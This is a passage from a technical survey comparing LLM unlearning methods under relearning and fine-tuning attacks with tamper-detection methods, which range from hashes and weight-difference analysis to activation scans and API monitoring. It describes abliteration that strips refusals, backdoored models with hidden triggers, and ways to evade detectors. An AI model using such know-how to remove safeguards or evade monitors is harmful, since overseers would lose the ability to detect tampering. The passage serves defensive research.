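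| Fine-tuning | NPO | Sharpness-aware NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 texts, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 texts, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 texts, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63% | 41% |

The gain is modest, because an attacker who has 20 suitable texts can probably find 60. The nudge must also be the right size, since 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. The comparison is fair because the two versions did similar damage to general ability, with MMLU scores of 44% for ordinary NPO and 42% for the sharpness-aware version. But the unedited Zephyr scores about 58%, so a developer might well reject both.

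*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which blames the fragility of unlearning on changes along the strongest directions in the activations, derives an estimate of how quickly fine-tuning reverses a change along each direction:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

*T* is the number of fine-tuning steps, σ*ₖ*² is how much the activations vary along direction *k*, and *c* is a constant. If *c*σ*ₖ*² is 1 for a strong direction, five steps reverse 99% of the change along it, but only 5% along a direction with a hundredth of that variance. The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the average activation's direction and the strongest other directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss, so the loss depends mainly on the weak directions.

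The experiments used Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker fine-tunes on some of the unlearned facts and the tester asks about the others. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0% on the hazardous biology questions.

| Method | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
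| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MLP Breaking is a forget loss that turns the outputs of certain units away from their original direction. CIR, a technique from 2025, removes the strongest directions from each weight update. The result in the last row is impressive because the model scored close to chance after the attack and had lost less than one point on MMLU. But most of the improvement was present without MCU, which added only about one point of resistance to plain RMU. The RMU baseline was also weak. It lost almost 20 points on MMLU, whereas Li and colleagues' RMU models lost one or two, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. In the same experiments, sharpness-aware training gave inconsistent gains.

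### Tests by other researchers

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They scored harm from 0 to 1 by how fully a reply helps with a harmful request. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

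The published TAR model was among the most resistant. Its worst result was 0.12 below the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that difference came from replies in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered one model's average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

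These tests measured refusal, not loss of knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about TAR as an unlearning method. They do show how much attack strength matters. Against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any model, even with tuned settings.

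According to Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues observed that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, whereas outside testers find resistance to only several hundred. A May 2026 study by Zloczower and colleagues found that defences against malicious fine-tuning fail when attackers adapt to them.

### Keeping the knowledge out during training

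The developer can instead try to stop the model from learning the material by filtering it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered data. Later papers cite the work as evidence that filtering withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning does.

Deciding what to filter is difficult. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the hazardous-biology classifier from that work catches 98% of the relevant texts, but only 44% of the texts it flags are relevant. Filtering with it removes over 8% of the training data, much of it harmless. A stricter threshold for flagging would keep more of the harmless text, but also more of the dangerous text.

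Their alternative is selective gradient masking (SGTM), which lets the model learn the dangerous material in a part of the network that the developer can delete afterwards. In one experiment, this part consisted of one attention head in 32 and 64 of every 2,048 other units. Training treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as dangerous | only the reserved weights change |
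| Labelled as harmless | the program sets the reserved weights to zero, and only the others change |
| Unlabelled | all weights can change |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method's main advantage is that, as Shilov and colleagues found, dangerous texts the classifier missed mostly changed the reserved weights too, presumably because those weights were already the most useful for predicting such texts.

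SGTM was compared with RMU and data filtering by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Each resulting model was then fine-tuned on biology text until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. This took 13 million tokens for RMU and 92 million for SGTM, about seven times as many. It took 85 million when only biology articles had been filtered out, and 92 million under a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM is therefore no harder to undo than strict filtering. It preserves more of the other knowledge for the same loss of biology, but training takes about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

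In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during the original training run. They removed the most medical fifth of a large collection of web text and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps could repair the side effects. Simple gradient ascent worked better than the six alternatives they tried.

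It mattered whether ordinary training and gradient ascent shared the running record of past gradients that training algorithms use to guide the next step. When they shared one record, the models seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, but they regained nearly all of the extra knowledge lost within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing also did much more damage to their knowledge of biology. Keeping separate records avoided most of these problems.

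To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained without filtering. The table shows how many million tokens this took. Token filtering hides individual medical words, and RMU was an extra edit to the filtered model.

| Model size (millions of weights) | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
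| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, DETER required 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone and 14 times as much as filtering followed by RMU. The side effects were small. Error on general text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, and DETER harmed performance on biology about half as much as RMU did.

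Even so, 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the model's training data. At around 7,000 tokens per paper, an attacker would need about 300 medical papers instead of 15. The gap widened with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model tested is small by current standards. Medicine is also only a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

Recovery after filtering took 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment and 0.1 million in this one. The experiments differ in their data, subject and the level of skill that counts as recovery, so a token count means little outside its own experiment. Only the ratios between methods in the same experiment are informative, and even those depend on the attack.

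### Why zero information does not guarantee slow recovery

Filtering seems to promise more than a favourable ratio. If a model never read the dangerous texts, its weights contain no information about them, and one might expect this to guarantee slow recovery. Rosati and colleagues prove that it does not with their example of recovery in one step. The model has a single weight *w* and has to tell apart two inputs, *x* = 1 and *x* = −1. The right answer is *x* itself, and the model outputs *wx*. With *w* = 0 the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss and its gradient are

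$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = w - 1$$

At *w* = 0 the gradient is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *w* to 1, and the model gives every answer correctly. It recovers immediately because the input already contains the distinction it needs. A large model trained on ordinary biology but no dangerous virology may be similar, since it already has much of what it needs to learn virology quickly.

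Now suppose the model has two weights and outputs *vwx*. If *v* = 1 and *w* = 0, a single step again restores the skill. If both are 0, the gradient is also 0, so gradient descent never moves either weight. Both models have the same output and no information about the answer. A guarantee based on information alone would have to cover both, so it cannot rule out recovery in one step.

The same problem arises in real language models. A part of each layer decides which words to relate to each other by multiplying two quantities, a query and a key. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 changes none of these products, so the model behaves exactly as before. But it does change how fast the model learns. Take a single product *s* = *qk*, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *s*. One training step with learning rate η changes the product by about

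$$\Delta s \approx -\eta\, g\,(q^2 + k^2)$$

With *q* = *k* = 1, the bracket is 2. With *q* = 8 and *k* = 1/8, it is about 64, so the same training step has 32 times the effect.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on strictly filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and kept 100 questions for testing. The results are averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median.

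| Model | Training questions correct | Test questions correct | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, query weights × 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, query weights ÷ 24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model slower to recover than the filtered one. Rescaling had a similar effect after unlearning. Rosati and colleagues removed two news topics from a very small language model. In a single run, rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover them from 280 to 25.

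Their conclusion that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for rescaling goes further than the experiment supports, although the mathematical result is general. On the test questions, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, though with only 100 questions that gap could be due to chance. They also did not report what happens when an attacker speeds up the unfiltered model in the same way. If it speeds up just as much, filtering would still provide its original advantage. They used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, and the formula for the effect of rescaling does not directly apply to the algorithms most people use for fine-tuning.

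Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and this amount of fine-tuning, and they accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attacker down. A developer can still use filtering to slow attackers, but cannot infer from the absence of data how long the protection will last.

### What makes the comparison fair

A new method should be compared with ordinary unlearning that does the same amount of damage to other skills. TAR's advantage over RMU is hard to interpret because TAR did about eight times as much damage in the biology experiment. A heavier RMU edit would have been the right baseline, though it might not have resisted any better, since Deeb and Roger could still recover most facts after RMU had ruined a model's other knowledge. Sondej and colleagues controlled for this by running hundreds of trials for each method and rejecting every trial that exceeded a fixed limit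 on damage.

The limit should apply to the attacker too. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without this limit, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A model that degraded may agree to help with anything but be too incapable to help much.

Attackers also need equal budgets, which should include preparation. Rescaling a model takes very little compute, since it needs only one pass over some of the weights, whereas trying 40 settings requires 40 training runs.

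Above all, the tester has to tune the attack separately for each model. In another of Rosati and colleagues' experiments, a small component that had lost all information about news topics relearned them in a single step. When the researchers shrank the fixed weights that feed the component to 2% of their original size, relearning took about 300 steps at the same learning rate. At 1%, the component still hadn't relearned the topics at the 500-step limit. An attacker could cancel the effect of the shrinking exactly by raising the learning rate, so a tester who tunes the attack on the baseline and then reuses the settings could mistake this change of scale for a better defence.

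Glarou and Jaggi come close to meeting all these conditions. Their models had similar errors on general text, and they chose the best learning rate and schedule for attacking each one. They did not test other changes to the weights, so it is unknown how much of the twentyfold gain would remain after rescaling the weights.

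## How tamper detection works

People who receive a copy of a model cannot tell from its safeguards, however sturdy, whether somebody has already changed it. What they can find out depends on what they can examine. Some have the file and a published checksum to check it against, some also have a reference model, and some can only send prompts to a model on another company's server.

### Comparing files

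A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from every bit of a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code has 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the code's bits. The developer publishes the code for the original file, and the recipient calculates the code for their copy. If the two codes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

A hash detects smaller changes than any other method, but it cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, notes that hashes fail when somebody has altered a file for a legitimate reason, such as compression or conversion to another format. The hash changes completely whether a user has converted the weights from fp32 to bf16 or an attacker has removed the model's refusals.

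A hash can also match after someone has fine-tuned the model. If the updates are so small that rounding to bf16 erases all of them, the saved weights are identical to the originals, and the match is correct.

Hashes work well for detecting that an attacker has swapped a file on a download server, provided the recipient gets the published hash from a source the attacker cannot alter. They are little help with fine-tuned versions, which differ from the original on purpose.

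### Comparing weights with a reference model

A checker who has both sets of weights can look at what changed. WeightWatch, the detector that Zhong and Raghunathan built on weight differences, starts by subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time. It then applies singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

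Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activations point along the direction *vᵢ* and adds the direction *uᵢ* to the output in proportion. The number σ*ᵢ* is the piece's strength, and the strongest piece comes first. In the earlier two-dimensional RMU example, the weight difference has only one piece, with σ = 5, *u* ≈ (0.45, 0.89) and *v* ≈ (0.89, −0.45).

A 4096 × 4096 matrix can have up to 4,096 pieces. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest pieces from each of the two matrices that write a layer's output. They expect the output directions of these pieces to correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning added.

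The last step is to monitor the model while it runs. For every token, the program calculates the cosine similarity between the activation and each of the chosen directions. It first does this for ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest value for each direction. Later, it flags any input that produces a value outside the range for any direction. If ordinary conversations produced values from −0.10 to 0.15 for one direction and a new prompt produces 0.40, the program flags the prompt and raises the top of the range to 0.40.

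This design limits false positives in a predictable way. After *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high along a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, this gives roughly

$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

With 1,000 directions and 100,000 ordinary inputs, at most about 2% of further ordinary inputs would raise a flag.

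Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of backdoored Llama-2 7B model, which complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic". For eight of the nine, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the triggered prompts by the end of the model's reply, with false positive rates below 1% on both ordinary conversations and MMLU questions. Their results show 67% for the ninth, although they give a range of 93% to 100% for all nine.

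That model reacted to any of three triggers, and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a replacement with rarer triggers, the share of prompts flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 70%. Common trigger words are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

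Detection is much less reliable without a reference model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the weights of five of the backdoored models directly, without subtracting the reference model's weights, detection by the end of the reply ranged from 7% to 100%, even with a false positive rate of about 10%. With the subtraction, it was at least 99% on all five. BEAT, a detector that relies only on a model's replies, caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered prompts on these models at a false positive rate of 2%.

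Zhong and Raghunathan did not measure the smallest edit that WeightWatch can detect. The closest evidence comes from copies they saved while training nine of the backdoored models. The backdoors matured at around 250 training steps. At step 100, after 400 training examples, the method already flagged every triggered prompt in six of the models and between 71% and 85% in the other three. Halving every weight change would not change the directions *uᵢ*, so a small edit is not necessarily harder to find in the weights. But it might move the activations less and stay inside the normal ranges.

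WeightWatch cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to three ordinary public chat models, the leading directions reflected refusals, mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Some of these findings were accurate. For example, the emoji directions were most common in Qwen, which used emoji in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. An auditor can learn a lot from these directions, but a person still has to decide which ones are worrying.

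The method also flags individual inputs rather than whole models, so it cannot detect a backdoor unless someone sends a prompt containing the trigger while the monitor is running. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could evade it.

### Measuring activations

In its basic form, Messenger's scanner, AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), needs only the suspect model. It relies on the clear difference that safety training creates between activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety training often shrinks that difference.

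The scanner uses pairs of prompts that are similar in wording, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse at home. There are 16 pairs for each of three topics. For each topic, it subtracts the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones, which gives a direction. It then measures how far each prompt's activation lies along that direction and calculates

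$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sqrt{\left(s_{\text{harmful}}^2 + s_{\text{harmless}}^2\right)/2}}$$

Here μ is the average position of a group of prompts and *s* is the group's standard deviation, a measure of its spread. If the averages are 9 and 1 and both standard deviations are 2, the separation is 4. Messenger treats a separation above 3.5 as a pass, one below 2 as critical, and anything in between as a warning. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

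Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models. Seven had ordinary instruction training, two had none, two were abliterated, and three were "uncensored" versions fine-tuned to comply with any request. Messenger set the thresholds using 13 models, classified the remaining one, and did this for each model in turn, so that no model influenced the thresholds used to classify it. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 88%.

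Two of the four errors are due more to the labels than to the scanner. Mistral-7B-Instruct is labeled normal, but its separation was only 1.39 and it complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a separate test, so the scanner's critical rating seems fair. The scanner also rated an abliterated Llama model critical when the label was only a warning, and that model complied with 93% of the requests.

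The other two errors are real misses. DarkIdol is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to be uncensored. It complied with 19 of 20 harmful requests, which Messenger scores as 97%, presumably because the remaining reply complied in part. Its separation was 5.45, close to the original model's 5.67, and it stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger checked. Messenger suspects that the fine-tuning changed how the last part of the model turns activations into words, but has not verified this. Apparently, a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally and yet answer the harmful ones.

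The scanner's other miss was an abliterated Gemma model that complied with all 20 requests. Its separation was 4.54, compared with 4.66 for the original. For such cases, AMS also compares the suspect model with stored measurements from a reference model. To pass, the suspect model's direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the reference direction, and its separation must be within 20% of the reference value.

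Messenger counts the Gemma model as caught by this test, but that verdict depends on which layer the tester checks. At the layer with the clearest separation, which the scanner normally uses, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the limits. In some middle layers, however, the similarity fell as low as 0.70.

Compression barely affects AMS. Rounding the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits changed its separation by at most 4.4%, so AMS would not flag a compressed copy as tampered with, whereas a hash check would. AMS is also designed to check safety specifically, so in principle it should not flag fine-tuning on cookery or law. However, the 14 models included no harmless fine-tuned versions like these, so Messenger's results don't show how often AMS would flag them.

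Messenger also did not measure the smallest edit that AMS can detect, and small edits would probably go undetected. When Messenger recalculated the separation with different random selections of the same prompt pairs, the typical 95% interval was 3.4 units wide, more than twice the distance between a critical rating and a pass. The scanner also tends to overestimate the separation, because it selects the direction and layer that best separate its own prompts. One Llama model scored 8.37, above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

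### Combining weights and activations

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines a measure of each kind to find models that have lost their refusals. Both measures need a reference model. The activation measure uses 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find a refusal direction *r* at each of the middle layers of the reference model. It then calculates how far apart the two groups of prompts lie along that direction and divides the suspect's result by the reference model's:

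$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap}(\text{suspect})}{\text{gap}(\text{reference})}, \qquad \text{gap} = \text{average over layers of } (\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})\cdot r$$

Here each μ is a group's average activation. An intact model has a ρ near 1, and ρ falls towards 0 as refusal disappears.

The weight measure comes from the same decomposition as WeightWatch. It is the share of the weight difference, in squared size, that lies in the strongest piece:

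$$E = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

If the strengths are 3, 1, 1 and 1, then *E* is 9/12, or 0.75. Simple abliteration deletes one direction from a matrix, so the difference has a single piece and *E* is 1. A change spread evenly over 4,096 directions would give an *E* of about 0.0002. Hurtado averages *E* over the middle layers as well.

To add the two measures, Hurtado puts them on the same scale by counting how many standard deviations each one lies above its average in a comparison group of models:

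$$\text{score} = z(-\rho) + z(E)$$

Each measure covers a weakness of the other. Some abliteration tools remove refusal along several directions at once, which ρ can miss because it measures along only one direction per layer. Their edits are still low-rank, so *E* stays high. But *E* can also be high for low-rank edits that do no harm. When Hurtado deleted a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, *E* was 1, although the model still refused harmful requests and ρ was 0.99. *E* was also 1 for a model that Hurtado had trained to refuse more.

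The main test covered 57 abliterated models and 37 harmless variants from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Most of the harmless variants were ordinary fine-tuned models, and nine were merges, which combine the weights of several models. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for ρ alone and 0.90 for *E* alone.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of tampered models that a detector catches against the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. This test has 57 × 37 = 2,109 pairs of one tampered and one harmless model, and the score ranked about 2,000 of them correctly.

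A platform also has to pick a threshold, and the next model uploaded may come from a new family. Hurtado therefore set the threshold using all but one family, tested it on the family left out, and repeated this for each family. The audit caught 90% of the abliterated models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. On the same models, AMS caught only 35% without a reference and 42% with one, though the developer of a competing method ran that comparison.

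A false positive rate of 11% is high for a platform whose uploads are mostly harmless. If 20 of 1,000 uploads were abliterated, the audit would catch about 18 of them but also flag about 108 of the other 980, so only one flag in seven would be correct. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to manual review, not rejection. The actual false positive rate could be even higher, because the harmless models did not include any trained to refuse more.

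The audit comes closer than WeightWatch to separating harmful from harmless changes, but only for the loss of refusals. It is not designed to detect new knowledge of chemical weapons, for example. Hurtado did not look for the smallest detectable edit either, and all 57 abliterated models had clearly stopped refusing. *E* does not depend on the size of an edit, since doubling every weight change leaves it the same, but a partial loss of refusal would lower ρ only partly, so the audit might miss it.

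The audit's result depends on a trustworthy reference. Using the wrong reference by mistake does limited damage. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen model with the version from before instruction training, instead of its true predecessor, *E* fell only from 1 to 0.77 and the audit still flagged the model. But if someone chose the reference to deceive, the result is worthless. Hurtado therefore advises platforms to obtain the reference through a hash signed by the publisher, and to refuse references supplied by the uploader.

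An owner who has full access to a model's weights and knows about the audit can also defeat the audit. Hurtado demonstrated this on one Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The altered model passed both parts of the audit, gave unsafe replies to all 20 test prompts, and scored 58% on MMLU, down from 59%. Ordinary fine-tuning did not have this effect in six other Qwen models, where *E* stayed high even as the models lost their refusals. The audit is therefore useful against people who don't try to hide their changes. This may include most uploaders, since many advertise their models as uncensored.

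### Watching a model through an API

Many people use models that run on another company's servers, through an API (a connection over which their programs send prompts and receive replies). They cannot examine the model's weights or activations, but they can check whether its behavior has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this by sending the prompt "x" and requesting a one-token reply.

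Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. On OpenRouter, which gives access to hundreds of models, 23% of the endpoints that responded did this, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. Editing a model's weights generally shifts all these values slightly, even when the edit targets a subject unrelated to the prompt.

The numbers also fluctuate when the model has not changed, because servers process several users' requests together and the mix affects the rounding. A simple comparison would therefore raise constant false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt several times in each period, average the log probability of each token, and calculate

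$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}} - \bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

Here *m* is the number of different tokens observed and *āᵢ* is the average log probability of token *i*. Suppose two tokens have averages of −0.50 and −1.20 before and −0.53 and −1.13 after. The averages differ by 0.03 and 0.07, so *S* is 0.05.

A permutation test checks whether that is more than chance. The program pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates *S*, repeating this many times. If the model has not changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real *S* should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real value. If this happens in 4 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester would normally conclude that something has changed.

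### TinyChange and its graded edits

To find out how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, with edits that range from tiny to severe:

| Edit | Range |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step |
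| Setting weights to zero, either the smallest or a random selection | from 1 in 1,024 weights to all of them |
| Adding random noise to every weight | standard deviation from 0.00003 to 1 |

They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. Model Equality Testing (MET) compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts, and the other method compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The next table gives each method's overall AUROC, the smallest share of zeroed weights it could detect with an AUROC of 0.9, and the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

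| Method | Overall AUROC | Smallest detectable share of weights | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET | 0.67 | 1 in 2 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | 1 in 1,024 or fewer | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The learning rate was only 0.000001 and the weights were in bf16, so rounding probably erased the change to all but the smallest weights. The algebra test was much worse at detecting small edits because it recorded only whether each answer was right.

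All three methods had difficulty detecting low-rank fine-tuning, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to how little it changes the weights. In the smallest model, one low-rank step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step did, and 256 low-rank steps moved them about as far as a single ordinary step. A checker with access to the weights and a reference would have an advantage here, since low-rank edits are the easiest kind to find by comparing weights.

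Monitoring real services requires a much higher threshold than these experiments suggest. An hourly test with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year for each model. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 connections for more than four months, they reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1 means the probabilities of the observed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. One gentle fine-tuning step would be very unlikely to meet that condition.

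Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change. The method cannot distinguish tampering from new hardware, different software or an ordinary update, and the researchers do not try to, because any of these could matter to a user. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the service made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text.

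### Border inputs

Most APIs do not return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token, much like "Ottawa" and "Toronto" in the earlier example.

These prompts are most sensitive when the temperature is low. The temperature *T* controls how random the replies are. A token with raw score *z* gets a probability proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*). Suppose two tokens are tied and an edit raises the score of one by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, which would take thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. But if one token had led by 5 points, its probability at that temperature would have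 been practically 100% before and after the edit.

Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general. As the temperature approaches 0, the signal from a small edit, relative to random variation, vanishes if one token has the highest score and grows without limit for almost every possible edit if tokens tie for the highest. Although exact ties should hardly ever occur in theory, they are fairly common in practice, partly because computers round the scores and partly because servers add their own small variations.

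To find such prompts, B3IT sends many very short ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different replies. It then collects 50 replies to each as a reference. Later it sends the prompts again and compares the replies. In the simplest version, a change has occurred if a token appears in one set of replies and never in the other. If *k* tokens are tied, and there are *n*₁ replies before and *n*₂ after, the chance of a false alarm is at most

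$$k\left(q^{n_1} + q^{n_2}\right), \qquad q = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

Here *q* is the chance that a single reply does not show a particular one of the tied tokens.

With two tied tokens, 50 earlier replies and only 3 later ones, there is a 25% chance that the later replies will all agree by luck. Ten later replies would reduce this to about 0.2%. To keep the number of requests low, Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts with three later replies each. They measure how far the tokens' shares have shifted for each prompt, then average the results.

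On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90 on the fine-tuning edits and cost $2.20 a year. The closest other text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. For a single fine-tuning step, B3IT's AUROC was 0.87. It can therefore detect changes about as small as log-probability tracking can, but not reliably enough for a single test to be conclusive.

B3IT does not work on every connection. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 connections they examined, and private reasoning hides the start of some models' replies. Like log-probability tracking, B3IT also cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

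They also monitored 53 connections for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. A public log from the provider Together AI confirms one of them. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, which has about twice as many weights. This is evidence that the method works on real services, but replacing a whole model is a far larger change than the single fine-tuning steps in the benchmark.

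## Unlearning and tamper detection compared on the same edits

No single score can rank unlearning against tamper detection, because unlearning aims to remove harmful knowledge and tamper detection checks whether the weights have changed. An exact copy of a model with extensive knowledge of dangerous viruses therefore passes every tamper check, while fine-tuning an unlearned model makes it fail a hash check even if the harmful knowledge has not returned.

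Unlearning tests and tamper detectors can be compared by how each responds to the same edit. No published study seems to have run both a test on the topic to be forgotten and a range of tamper detectors on one set of altered models. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* comes closest. It reports ordinary accuracy scores alongside measures of how far the model's internal representations have moved, but it was designed to evaluate unlearning, not to classify unknown copies of a model. The comparison below therefore draws on separate experiments, most of them on different models.

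### Five edits and five checks

The table assumes that a developer has published a model after unlearning hazardous biology from it, and that somebody then edits a copy. The published model is the reference. "Measured" means researchers observed the outcome on some model, though often not an unlearned one. "Inferred" means the outcome follows from how the check works or from results on a similar edit.

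| Edit | Forget-topic test | Hash | Weight difference | Activation scan for refusal | API monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | anything from no change to a large return of forgotten text (measured) | changes (inferred) | probably no flag (inferred) | no flag after 4-bit compression (measured) | probably flags (inferred) |
| Harmless fine-tuning | score can rise by 41 points (measured) | changes (inferred) | flags 11% of harmless variants (measured) | flags 6% to 27% (measured) | can detect a single training step (measured) |
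| Abliteration | almost no change (measured) | changes (inferred) | flags 72% (measured) | flags 35% to 83% (measured) | probably flags (inferred) |
| Relearning of the removed topic | score rises (measured) | changes (inferred) | uncertain (inferred) | probably no flag (inferred) | probably flags (inferred) |
| Hidden trigger | almost certainly no change (inferred) | changes (inferred) | flags 67% to 100% of replies to prompts with the trigger (measured) | probably no flag (inferred) | probably flags (inferred) |

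The percentages for abliteration and harmless variants come from Hurtado's tests on model families not used to set the threshold. The weight-difference figures are for *E*, the share of the weight change in its strongest direction. The ranges for activation scans cover Hurtado's measure and Messenger's scanner, AMS, with and without a reference. The scan that caught the most abliterated models (83%) also raised the most false alarms (27%), and the one that caught the fewest (35%) raised the fewest (6%).

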